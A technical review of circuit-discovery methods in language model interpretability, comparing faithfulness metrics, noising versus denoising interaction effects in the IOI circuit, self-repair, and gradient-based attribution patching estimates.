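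If f is 1.3 for half of the range of circuit sizes and 0.7 for the rest, CPR is 1 and CMD is 0.3. A method whose circuits always scored 1 would also have a CPR of 1, but its CMD would be 0. CMD therefore detects errors that cancel across circuit sizes, but not necessarily errors that cancel across prompts. Wu and Barez write the formula using the model's and circuit's overall performance on the dataset, so the 130% and 70% prompts average out before CMD takes the absolute value.

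CPR and CMD both keep the same denominator, so a small gap inflates both. CPR also keeps increasing as scores rise above 1, so a method can raise it by leaving out suppressive components, which is a problem only if the researcher wants to explain those too. CMD penalizes f = 1.5 and f = 0.5 equally, so someone who sees only the CMD can't tell them apart. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for instance, reports only CMD when comparing methods on the benchmark's Llama 3.1 tasks.

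*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) notes that CMD can penalize a method for correctly finding a suppressive component. In the model with two helpful heads and one suppressive head, a circuit containing one helpful head and the suppressive head has a faithfulness of (4 − 4) / 4 = 0. Dropping the suppressive head raises it to 1. At that circuit size, CMD gives a better score to the method that missed the suppressive head than to the one that found it.

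The areas also depend little on small circuits. The integral runs over the proportion of edges, so circuits with less than 1% of the edges cover only a hundredth of the range. Researchers often hope to understand these small circuits, so their part of the curve is worth examining separately.

### Normalized deviation faithfulness

Wu and Barez propose a bounded score for individual prompts, normalized deviation faithfulness (NDF):

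NDF = 1 − min(|m(full model) − m(circuit)| / |m(full model) − m(corrupted run)|, 1)

Here m is again the output metric. If f is the ordinary faithfulness score, the formula equals 1 − min(|1 − f|, 1). It caps the distance from 1 that CMD uses at 1, then subtracts the result from 1 so that higher is better. Because it does this before averaging over prompts, the circuit that scores 130% on half of the prompts and 70% on the rest gets 0.7 on each prompt and overall. In the two-prompt example at the start, recoveries of 50% and 500% become 0.5 and 0, for a mean of 0.25 instead of 2.75.

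Wu and Barez illustrate the difference with three marketing questions from MMLU. The metric is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. The corrupted prompt keeps the options but replaces the question with "Which is the most possible answer?"

| Question | Full model | Corrupted run | Circuit | Faithfulness | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
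| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

NDF is more stable, but it gives the same score of 0 to question 1, where the circuit does better than the model, and question 3, where the circuit loses a nearly certain right answer. On question 2, the gap is negative because the model does better without access to the question. The circuit scores 0.68 for staying close to the model, but with a negative gap it is hard to say what behaviour it has recovered.

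NDF also has the small-denominator problem. An error of 0.08 would give an NDF of about 0.33 on question 1, 0.64 on question 2 and 0.81 on question 3, because the gaps differ. As the gap approaches zero, any fixed error eventually scores 0. The cap keeps such a prompt from dominating the average, but the prompt now counts as a complete failure instead of an enormous success.

Capping also raises the score of a bad circuit. Random circuits have an average NDF of about 0.1–0.2 on the multiple-choice tasks, because a few come close to the model's behavior by chance and no prompt can score below zero to offset them. That range is the baseline for Wu and Barez's main MMLU result, an average NDF of about 0.6 using 1.3% of the edges.

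Some evidence suggests that NDF measures something useful. For each of 32 gender-biased prompts, Wu and Barez removed gender-related features found in the best and worst of ten circuits, as ranked by NDF. The bias fell by an average of 0.81 logits with the best circuits and 0.23 with the worst. They didn't compare NDF with ordinary faithfulness here, so the results don't show which is the better guide.

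### Rank recovery

Kulumba and colleagues avoid the denominator altogether. Each of their test cases is a triplet consisting of a passage, a second passage by the same authors and a third by different authors. The clean score compares the first passage with the second, and the corrupted score compares it with the third. These scores can be so close together that even a tiny change produces an enormous recovery percentage. Their main results therefore use rank recovery:

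rank recovery = triplets ranked correctly after patching / triplets ranked correctly by the clean model

Ranking accuracy is the fraction of triplets in which the passage by the same authors has the higher score, and chance is 0.5. The averaging model first exceeds 0.75 at layer 10 of its 23, and the token-by-token model does so at layer 16. A near-zero gap cannot inflate the result, because each triplet contributes either 0 or 1.

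But this makes rank recovery a threshold measure, with the same flat regions as accuracy. It also covers only triplets that the clean model gets right. In the hardest group, where the two sets of authors overlap, 28 of 50 triplets remain for the averaging model and 32 for the token-by-token model, so the two curves don't cover quite the same cases.

Kulumba and colleagues ran into the first limitation when they tracked how the models develop during training. Rank recovery was too coarse to show a signal that emerges gradually, so they went back to percentage recovery. They attribute the extreme values on the resulting plots to the percentage's known instability.

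### Signed ratios and invalid gaps

CircuitKIT keeps the ordinary faithfulness ratio and its sign, but marks the result invalid if the gap is negative or smaller than a chosen cutoff. Keeping the sign preserves information that clamping and NDF discard, such as the difference between −0.35 and −2.61. Of the three MMLU questions, CircuitKIT would mark question 2 invalid instead of scoring it 0.68. Whether the result for question 1 is valid would depend on the cutoff, since its gap is 0.12.

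Excluding prompts with small or negative gaps skews the average toward easier prompts, because the model often barely performs the task on the excluded ones. A gap just above the cutoff can still produce an extreme ratio. Researchers who exclude individual prompts this way should therefore report the cutoff and how many prompts it removed.

An invalid ratio can also hide a strong result. Seth and colleagues compared discovered circuits with random circuits of the same size on two tasks in six models, dividing the discovered circuit's metric by the random circuit's. In seven of the twelve comparisons, the random circuit's metric was zero or negative, so the library printed a symbol instead of a ratio. The circuits differed most clearly in these seven cases, because only the discovered circuit favoured the right answer.

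Some researchers change the denominator instead. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) divides by the absolute value of the gap, or by 1 if the gap is exactly zero. With the absolute value, higher scores always indicate movement towards the right answer, even on prompts where the model is wrong. But if the gap is negative, a patch that perfectly restores the clean run scores −1 instead of 1. The rule for zero gaps doesn't help with a gap of 0.001, which still multiplies every effect by a thousand. When the rule does apply, the score is in raw logits but is averaged with the fractions from the other prompts.

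## What does patching one component miss when components interact?

Patching one component can give misleading results even when the output metric is far from saturation and the gap is large. The patch's effect depends on the other components' activations, so the same component can look essential in one direction of patching and irrelevant in the other.

### Two gates

Suppose two components, A and B, form an OR gate, so the output is 1 if at least one of them is on. Both are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. Noising A turns it off in the clean run, but B is still on, so the output stays at 1 and A seems not to matter. Noising B gives the same result. Denoising either component turns it on in the corrupted run, which changes the output from 0 to 1, so each seems to account for the whole behaviour on its own.

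In an AND gate, the output is 1 only if both components are on. Noising either one destroys the behaviour, but denoising only one does not restore it because the other is still off.

To compare these cases, we can write the metric as Y(component, rest), where 1 means clean and 0 means corrupted. Y(1, 1) is the metric on the clean run, and Y(0, 0) is the metric on the corrupted run. Denoising the component gives Y(1, 0), and noising it gives Y(0, 1).

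| Structure | Y(1, 1) | Y(1, 0) | Y(0, 1) | Y(0, 0) | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Noising minus denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Sum (A + B) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is the interaction effect. It is zero when the components' contributions add, negative when the components can substitute for each other, and positive when each depends on the other.

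### The interaction effect

Vaidvanathan and colleagues derive this term for transformers, using definitions from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that splits a cause's total effect among the routes it takes. In a transformer, "the rest" is everything that reaches later layers without passing through the component, including the residual stream it adds to and the other heads in its layer. Every component has such a bypass. The definitions are:

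- The pure indirect effect is Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0), which denoising measures.
- The natural indirect effect is Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1), which noising measures.
- The pure direct effect is Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0), the change that the rest produces while the component keeps its corrupted value.
- The total effect is Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0), which is the gap.

Adding and subtracting the denoising effect gives:

noising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)

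= [Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)] + [Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)]

= pure indirect effect + interaction effect

By the same algebra, the gap is the sum of the pure indirect effect, the pure direct effect and the interaction. This sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for the OR gate and 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 for the AND gate.

Denoising measures what a component does while the rest of the model is in its corrupted state, so even an effect described as "pure" depends on context. Neither denoising nor noising is more correct, because swapping the labels of the clean and corrupted prompts turns one into the other.

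### Why similar prompts produce smaller interactions

Let δ_M be the component's clean output minus its corrupted output, and let δ_B be the same difference for the bypass. Both are added to the same residual stream. If z is the corrupted stream, the four runs produce the streams z, z + δ_M, z + δ_B and z + δ_M + δ_B, which are the corners of a parallelogram.

Suppose the metric is an affine function of this stream, c + w·z, for some constant c and fixed vector w. Patching the component then changes the metric by w·δ_M, whichever corner we start from. Noising and denoising give the same effect, so the interaction is zero.

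The simplest curved case is a product. If the component supplies x, the rest supplies y and the metric is xy, then the denoising effect is y × δx, with y at its corrupted value, and the interaction is δx × δy. Halving both δx and δy halves the denoising effect but cuts the interaction to a quarter, so interactions shrink faster than individual effects as the two prompts become more alike.

For any smooth computation, Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that:

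interaction = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (largest curvature on the parallelogram)

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, averaged over the parallelogram. The second line is only an upper bound, because components can have no interaction even when the two prompts are far apart, if the metric doesn't curve in the relevant directions. The same curvature causes errors in gradient-based estimates of patching effects.

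Inputs can interact even in a piecewise-linear computation. For example, max(0, x + y − 1) is an AND gate when x and y are 0 or 1, because the four combinations of x and y don't all fall on the same linear piece. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found very small interactions in models built with Tracr, a tool that compiles hand-written programs into transformer weights. Benchmarks that use such models may be too easy, since real language models have much larger interactions.

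They also moved the patched activations of six heads gradually between their clean and corrupted values. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance, as the formula predicts when the curvature stays about the same.

To see how much this matters for localization, they ranked the attention heads in GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M and Qwen2.5-0.5B by mean noising effect and by mean denoising effect. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

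| Task | Difference between the prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | Singular or plural subject | 0.989 |
| IOI | The two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | A different profession | 0.826 |
| Greater-than | A different starting year | 0.517 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |

Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the similarity of the prompts. For the swapped names, there may be another reason. Reversing a pair of these prompts turns noising into denoising, so if a dataset contains every pair in both orders, each head's mean noising and denoising effects are equal by construction. The interactions on individual pairs could still be large, and under this corruption they averaged close to zero but varied widely from pair to pair. A high correlation between averages therefore doesn't show that the direction of patching is unimportant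 on a given prompt.

The low correlations also need some caution, because most heads in a model have very little effect on any one task and the order of those heads is partly noise. For IOI, it therefore helps to look at which heads changed rank.

### The heads in the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues sort the 26 heads of the IOI circuit into seven groups. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they work as follows:

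- Three duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has appeared before, and where.
- Two previous token heads copy information about the first "John" to the token after it.
- Four induction heads use that information to produce a second signal that "John" is a repeat.
- Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry these signals to the last position, where they steer the name movers away from "John".
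- Three name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.
- Two negative name movers also attend to names but lower their logits.
- Eight backup name movers take over some of the copying when the name movers are out of action.

The circuit works partly like an OR gate, because several heads can copy the name, and partly like an AND gate, because copying the right name also requires a signal about which name to avoid.

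Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched all 144 heads in both directions on 1,000 pairs of prompts, using the corruption with three unrelated names. The table shows nine of the circuit's heads, with mean effects in logits and ranks from the most positive effect (1) to the most negative (144).

| Head | Group | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect | Denoising rank | Noising rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
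| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.10 | Backup | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 9.0 | Backup | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
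| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect in the model, but noising it lowers performance by only 0.294 logits, about a ninth as much. Noising head 9.6 even improves performance slightly, so ranking heads by their noising effect would put this head, one of the three name movers, third from the bottom.

Most of the backup heads also rank lower under noising than under denoising. Seven of the eight are in the top 26 under denoising, compared with four under noising. Head 11.9, the lowest-ranked of those seven under denoising, falls from rank 16 to 33.

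Denoising misses the heads that detect the repeated name because the corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John". Restoring a duplicate token head provides the signal for which position later heads should avoid, but the name movers have no "Mary" to copy, so the signal can't affect the choice between the two names. With the swapped-name corruption, both names are present, and the same patch could have a large effect.

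In the full results for the circuit, the top 26 heads by signed effect include 19 circuit heads under noising and 14 under denoising. Together, the two lists cover 23 of the circuit's 26 heads, which is a fairly strong argument for running both. The missing three are the negative name movers and backup head 11.2. They have large negative effects in both directions, so they would appear in a ranking by absolute size.

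These are averages, and individual prompts vary a lot. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across pairs is larger than the absolute value of its mean. A head's average interaction may have the wrong sign for a particular prompt.

### Patching several components together

Noising one component at a time also fails to predict what happens when a researcher noises several. For two components, define the cross-interaction as:

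cross-interaction = effect of noising both − effect of noising A − effect of noising B

For the OR gate, this is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1, and for the AND gate it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. These signs are opposite to those for the single-component interaction. A positive value here means A matters more once B is gone.

On the greater-than task, for example, noising the MLP in layer 1 of GPT-2 small lowered the metric by 0.374, and noising the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Noising both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. The two MLPs apparently overlap, so scoring each separately understates how much they matter as a pair. The MLP in layer 0 has negative cross-interactions with the next three MLPs, as one would expect if they depend on its output.

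The sign of a cross-interaction doesn't identify the structure by itself, because a chain can produce a positive one when its last member hurts performance. In the IOI circuit, all eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have positive cross-interactions, even though these heads aren't backups for each other. The largest is 0.630, between 8.6 and 10.7. A likely explanation is that the S-inhibition heads direct the negative name movers towards "Mary". When the S-inhibition heads are removed, the negative name movers suppress "Mary" less, so removing them as well helps less.

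The effect of noising a set of components is the sum of their separate effects plus a cross-interaction for every subset of two or more. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million such subsets.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Before anyone worked out the interaction terms, researchers knew that some components make up for the loss of others. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident in 2022. When they knocked out all three name movers to check for missed copies, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then looked for heads that had begun to affect the output directly and selected the eight with the largest effects.

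This discovery also showed a weakness in faithfulness. If a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and either is enough for the task, one circuit alone gets a perfect score. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a completeness test, which removes the same components from the circuit and the full model and checks that they still perform alike. Their circuit did well when they removed random sets or entire groups of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, the circuit's and the model's performance differed by up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original logit difference.

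They suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for the behaviour, though it could still contribute to it in GPT-2.

McGrath and colleagues compared each layer's direct and total effects on the answer's logit, using 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the logit with the other layers held fixed. The total effect is how much the logit falls when the researcher ablates the layer and lets everything downstream respond. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation can also disrupt later layers.

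Later layers compensated for the ablation in two ways. A later attention layer sometimes increased its own contribution, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, lowered it less. Compensation was strongest when middle layers were ablated, restoring about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating a middle layer that directly contributes 1 logit would then reduce the answer's logit by only about 0.3.

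Suppose a backup component stays off while A has its expected value and supplies the missing contribution when A does not. In an ordinary OR gate, by contrast, B is on all along and doesn't react to the loss of A. Patching A gives the same results in both cases. If A is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, noising A has no effect, denoising A has an effect of 1, and the interaction is −1. To find out whether another component has stepped in, a researcher has to measure that component before and after the ablation, as McGrath and colleagues did.

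In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the work from whole layers and factual prompts to single heads and general text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit after ablation minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to that logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

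Self-repair has been found in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely. When the same head was ablated, the model sometimes compensated for almost none of the lost effect and sometimes for more than all of it, so that the ablation improved the prediction. A researcher therefore can't correct a noising score by multiplying it by a fixed factor.

Some of the repair doesn't come from other heads or MLPs at all. It comes from the final normalization. Removing a head often makes the final vector shorter, so the model divides it by a smaller scaling factor, which amplifies everything that remains. If S and S′ are the factors before and after ablation, then:

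change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose that the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets 38% of the loss, even though no other component changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect could account for about 30% of self-repair.

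Ablating one last-layer head in Pythia-160M usually shrank the LayerNorm scaling factor on the 2% of tokens where the head had its largest direct effect. The factor shrank on 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Some of what looks like redundancy in the model is therefore a side effect of removing the head's output vector.

### Searching in both directions

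*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs the same circuit search once with noising and once with denoising, then compares the edges each search selects. It treats edges found only by noising as parts of AND gates, edges found only by denoising as parts of OR gates, and edges found by both as contributing additively.

Chen and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small on IOI, greater-than and a grammatical agreement task, using three search methods and circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing the combined circuit from the model did more damage than removing a noising-only circuit with the same number of edges, which suggests that the combined search captures more of the redundant paths. But the two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful when run on their own. They acknowledge that this makes a practical advantage hard to demonstrate, and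 describe their contribution as mainly theoretical. Faithfulness is a poor test of that advantage, since a circuit can score high with only one branch of an OR gate.

In the IOI circuit, the OR gates almost always combined heads from the same functional group, while the AND gates usually combined heads from different groups. This is consistent with interchangeable copying heads that depend on a separate signal. Chen and colleagues also removed edges one and two at a time to check the labels. Removing a single OR edge changed the output very little, but this was almost guaranteed, because an edge gets the OR label only if the noising search missed it.

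The labels also depend on how many edges each search keeps. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will contain additive edges that the denoising circuit excludes only because it is smaller, and these will look like AND edges. Chen and colleagues reduce the problem by giving both circuits about the same number of edges. A strong component can still pass both cutoffs despite a large interaction. For example, name mover 10.0 would probably count as additive, although its noising effect (0.378) is less than half its denoising effect (0.821).

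### Should researchers try to remove interactions?

Many researchers would like one importance score per component that doesn't depend on interactions. Using only the denoising effect gives such a score in principle, but in the IOI experiment it leaves out most of the heads that detect the repeated name. Using more similar prompts also reduces interactions, but it changes which parts of the mechanism patching can detect. Averaging the noising and denoising effects gives each component a score of 0.5 in both the OR gate and the AND gate. Those scores add up to the total effect, but they don't distinguish two components that can replace each other from two that both have to work.

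Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue that interactions are a useful diagnostic. In the IOI circuit, the name movers have negative interactions, and the heads that supply the signal about the repeated name have positive ones. Measuring these interactions takes little extra compute, since a researcher who has already noised a component needs only one more patched run to denoise it.

I'd be more cautious about inferring a mechanism from the sign of the interaction. In their own results, four of the eight backup heads closely resemble name movers in how they attend and what they copy. All four have negative interactions, so one would expect them to matter more after the name movers are gone, but for three of them the noising effect changed by less than 0.02 logits. The interaction compares a head with everything that bypasses it, so some other part of the model may be covering for these three.

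Head 11.2 was the backup head that responded most. It normally lowers the logit difference, and its single-head interaction is almost exactly zero (0.002). When the name movers were ablated together, its noising effect rose by 0.596, from −0.359 to about +0.24, so it had begun to raise the logit difference. Ablating head 9.9 alone changed 11.2's effect by only 0.008. Neither the single-head interaction nor a test of 9.9 and 11.2 as a pair would have revealed this change.

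The IOI circuit is also an unusually favourable case, because Wang and colleagues had already identified the head groups by ablating them together. In a less familiar circuit, a large interaction is good evidence that a component's score depends on the state of the rest of the model, and it can help a researcher choose which groups to ablate next. However, a small interaction doesn't rule out a backup component.

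## Why do gradient-based estimates fail where the output is flat?

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every component. That is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small but not for individual neurons. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum et al., 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model, so patching each one would take 2.7 billion runs.

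Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, replaces these runs with an estimate. It uses the gradient of the metric, which is the rate at which the metric changes as an activation changes. For noising, the estimate is:

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · (gradient at the clean activation)

One backward pass yields the gradient for every component, so the whole sweep takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, however many components the model has. Researchers can then run real patches on the top-ranked components, which exposes any false positives. False negatives are more dangerous because nobody checks a component whose estimated effect is close to zero.

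*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) extended attribution patching to edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores each edge by multiplying the change in the upstream component's output by the gradient at the downstream component's input, then keeps the highest-scoring edges as the circuit. On two of three tasks, EAP recovered circuits previously found by hand more accurately than did ACDC, a slower algorithm that prunes edges by repeated activation patching.

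The individual scores were much less accurate. In the small model that completes a Python function's documentation, the R squared between estimated and measured effects was only 0.27. Syed and colleagues infer from the best-fit line's slope of 0.531 that attribution patching makes edges look about twice as important as they are.

That inference is doubtful for a typical edge. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads. The correlation here is √0.27 ≈ 0.52, close to the slope, so the estimated and measured effects have almost the same spread, and the low slope mostly reflects noise. The estimate does overstate the effect for the outliers, though. When Syed and colleagues moved one such edge gradually from its clean to its corrupted activation, the metric rose and then began to level off, while the estimate kept rising at the initial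 slope.

### The wrong slope

In the earlier model with two possible answers, p = sigmoid(d), and the logit difference d is 8 on the clean run and 0 on the corrupted run, so the true change in p is about 0.50. The table shows the predictions from different gradients if a single component controls d.

| Where the gradient is taken | Values of d | Estimated change in p |
|---|---|---|
| Clean end | 8 | 0.003 |
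| Corrupted end | 0 | 2.0 |
| Midpoints of five steps | 0.8, 2.4, 4.0, 5.6, 7.2 | 0.50 |
| Upper ends of five steps | 1.6, 3.2, 4.8, 6.4, 8.0 | 0.30 |
| Lower ends of five steps | 0, 1.6, 3.2, 4.8, 6.4 | 0.70 |

At d = 8 the slope is 0.000335, and multiplying it by 8 gives an estimate of 0.003, so attribution patching misses more than 99% of the effect. At d = 0 the slope is 0.25 and the estimate is 2.0, although a probability can't change by more than 1. Attribution patching can therefore make the same component look irrelevant under noising and four times too important under denoising.

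Using logit difference as the metric doesn't remove the problem, because attention weights inside the network also saturate. As Kramár and colleagues point out, when a patch changes a single key, the attention weight on that key's position follows a sigmoid. A head that already gives almost all of its attention to one position is on the flat part of that curve.

KL divergence from the clean output is the worst case for noising. It is at its minimum on the clean run, so its gradient there is exactly zero and every component scores zero. Syed and colleagues avoid this by using metrics such as logit difference.

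### Averaging gradients along a path

If one gradient is misleading, one remedy is to sample several. Integrated gradients, an older technique for explaining a network's output, moves the input gradually from one value to the other and averages the gradients along the way. The average slope times the distance is the total change in output, so the estimate approaches the exact change as the number of samples grows.

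With few samples, the estimate depends on where they fall. *EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formula, which divides the path from the corrupted to the clean value into steps and samples the end of each one. In the example above, this gives 0.30 with five samples and only 0.48 with fifty, whereas sampling the midpoints of five steps gives 0.50.

EAP-IG (Hanna et al., 2024) applies this idea to edges. It moves all the activations together, so five samples take five forward and five backward passes for the entire graph. But *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) explains that a joint path doesn't measure the effect of a single patch. In the AND gate, whose output can be written as the product xy, noising x has an effect of 1 and denoising it has none. Along the joint path, where both inputs fall from 1 to 0, the gradient with respect to x is y, which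 averages 0.5. EAP-IG's score therefore tends to 0.5, and extra samples don't bring it any closer to the noising effect.

Moving one head at a time recovers the exact patching effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, ten samples per head would take 10,240 backward passes for each prompt. Activation patching needs only 1,024 forward passes, so this version is useful for checking other estimates but doesn't save compute.

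Zhang and colleagues blame the remaining errors of EAP-IG on saturation regions, which they define as segments of the path where the gradient stays close to zero. For one edge on the IOI task, the gradient was almost zero over the first and last fifths of the straight path. The metric changes very little in such a region, so the region alone doesn't cause error. In the example above, the midpoint estimate is accurate even though half the path is nearly flat. Errors arise when there are few samples and most of them land in the flat part, leaving the steep part unmeasured.

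EAP-GP replaces the straight line with a path that depends on the model. Each step moves the activation in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output towards its corrupted output. The score is the average gradient along this path times the full difference between the clean and corrupted activations. A true path integral would multiply each gradient by the movement in its own step. Because EAP-GP does not do this, its scores are not guaranteed to match the actual change in the output.

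The update rule also fixes the length of each step at 1. If we apply it literally to the example, it visits d = 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3, gives an estimate of 0.12 and never reaches the corrupted value. Real activations have hundreds of dimensions in which a path can turn, so this result doesn't predict how well the method finds circuits.

EAP-GP often does better on that test. With 2.5% of the edges in GPT-2 small, its IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 80.1%, compared with 62.4% for EAP-IG and 56.9% for EAP. The calculation took 232.5 seconds for EAP-GP, 49.7 for EAP-IG and 12.6 for EAP. With 1% of the edges, EAP-IG was slightly ahead (42.5% against 41.1%). On the greater-than task, the paper gives two inconsistent sets of results for the same circuit size, so it is unclear whether EAP-GP or EAP-IG had higher faithfulness. Using more than five steps sometimes lowered EAP-GP's faithfulness, which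 is another sign that it works as a heuristic for ranking edges and not as an integral that converges.

### Repairs inside the attention mechanism

AtP*, a more targeted method from Kramár and colleagues, recomputes the attention weights exactly when a patch changes a query or a key, and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. This handles a saturated softmax however large the change is, provided that everything after the softmax is close to linear. Making this correction for all the queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes.

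The other part of AtP*, called GradDrop, deals with cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate becomes 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and the component drops far down the ranking.

GradDrop repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. It then sums the absolute values and divides by one less than the number of layers, because the pass that blocks the component's own layer always gives 0. In a 12-layer model where a single later layer carries the whole indirect effect, the pass that blocks that later layer gives 10 and the ten other nonzero passes give 0.1 each, so the score is 11/11 = 1.0. This matches the true effect exactly only by coincidence, but the score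 can no longer vanish just because two paths nearly cancel.

Kramár and colleagues tested these repairs on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In the largest model, on a prompt about cities and countries, most of the improvement among attention components came from the query and key repair. Many of the components that plain attribution patching missed were queries and keys whose patches substantially changed the attention weights, as one would expect if saturation caused the misses.

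The evidence for cancellation is more mixed. Of the three worst neuron errors that GradDrop corrected, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. Cancellation also tends to vary between prompts, so GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts. In that case, Kramár and colleagues recommend only the query and key repair for attention components, and plain attribution patching for neurons.

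These tests concern only rankings, so a researcher who needs the size of an effect still has to run the patch. To limit the risk of missing a large effect, Kramár and colleagues also patch random subsets of the lower-ranked components and calculate an upper bound on the largest effect among those components. The bound assumes that the effects of components patched together roughly add up.

Attention can also be flat for a reason that recomputing the softmax does not fix. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* studies heads that attend to several positions containing the same information.

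 Lowering one attention score shifts the weight to another position with the same content, so the head's output barely changes. If s_j is the attention weight on position j and g_j is the rate at which the metric m rises with that weight, the gradient with respect to the attention score a_j (the input to the softmax) is:

∂m/∂a_j = s_j × Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k)

Suppose the weights are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and g is 1, 1 and 0. The first two positions matter, but the gradient for each is only 0.49 × 0.02 ≈ 0.01. Patching either one alone would also have only a small effect, so attribution patching estimates that effect fairly accurately here, but the effect doesn't reveal that the positions matter.

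The paper's method, GIM, aims instead at the effect of changing several attention scores together. It makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It flattens the softmax by doubling its temperature. The weights in the example become 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, and the product of the first and third rises from 0.01 to 0.04.
- It treats the scaling factor in each normalization step as a constant, which removes the compensation that Rushing and Nanda found there.
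- It halves the gradient wherever two inputs are multiplied together. If an input of 3 becomes a query of 12 and a key of 15, their product is 180, and setting the input to zero removes 180. The ordinary gradient counts both routes in full and predicts 360.

GIM still needs only one backward pass, but it assumes that the interacting scores all change together and that a component feeds both sides of each product equally. For a component that affects only the query, halving the gradient makes a correct estimate too small.

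On the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, GIM's average CPR (the area under the faithfulness curve) was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP, but its CMD was only comparable to EAP-IG's. The softmax change may not be the main reason for the gains. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* tests GIM's three changes separately on a related task, finding the input words that matter most to an answer. With Llama-3.2-1B on yes-or-no questions, the full method scored 0.69, compared with 0.68 without the softmax change, 0.45 without the halving and 0.36 without the fixed normalization.

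### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang keep the single-patch effect as their target and add the next term of the Taylor series. If δ is the change in the activation, g the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian), then:

corrected estimate = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The full matrix H isn't needed, because a second backward pass gives the product Hδ directly. Zhang and Wang call this the Hessian-vector product (HVP) correction and report that it takes about three times as much compute as attribution patching. They also define a reliability score, the size of the second term divided by the size of the first. A high score means that curvature could change the estimate substantially.

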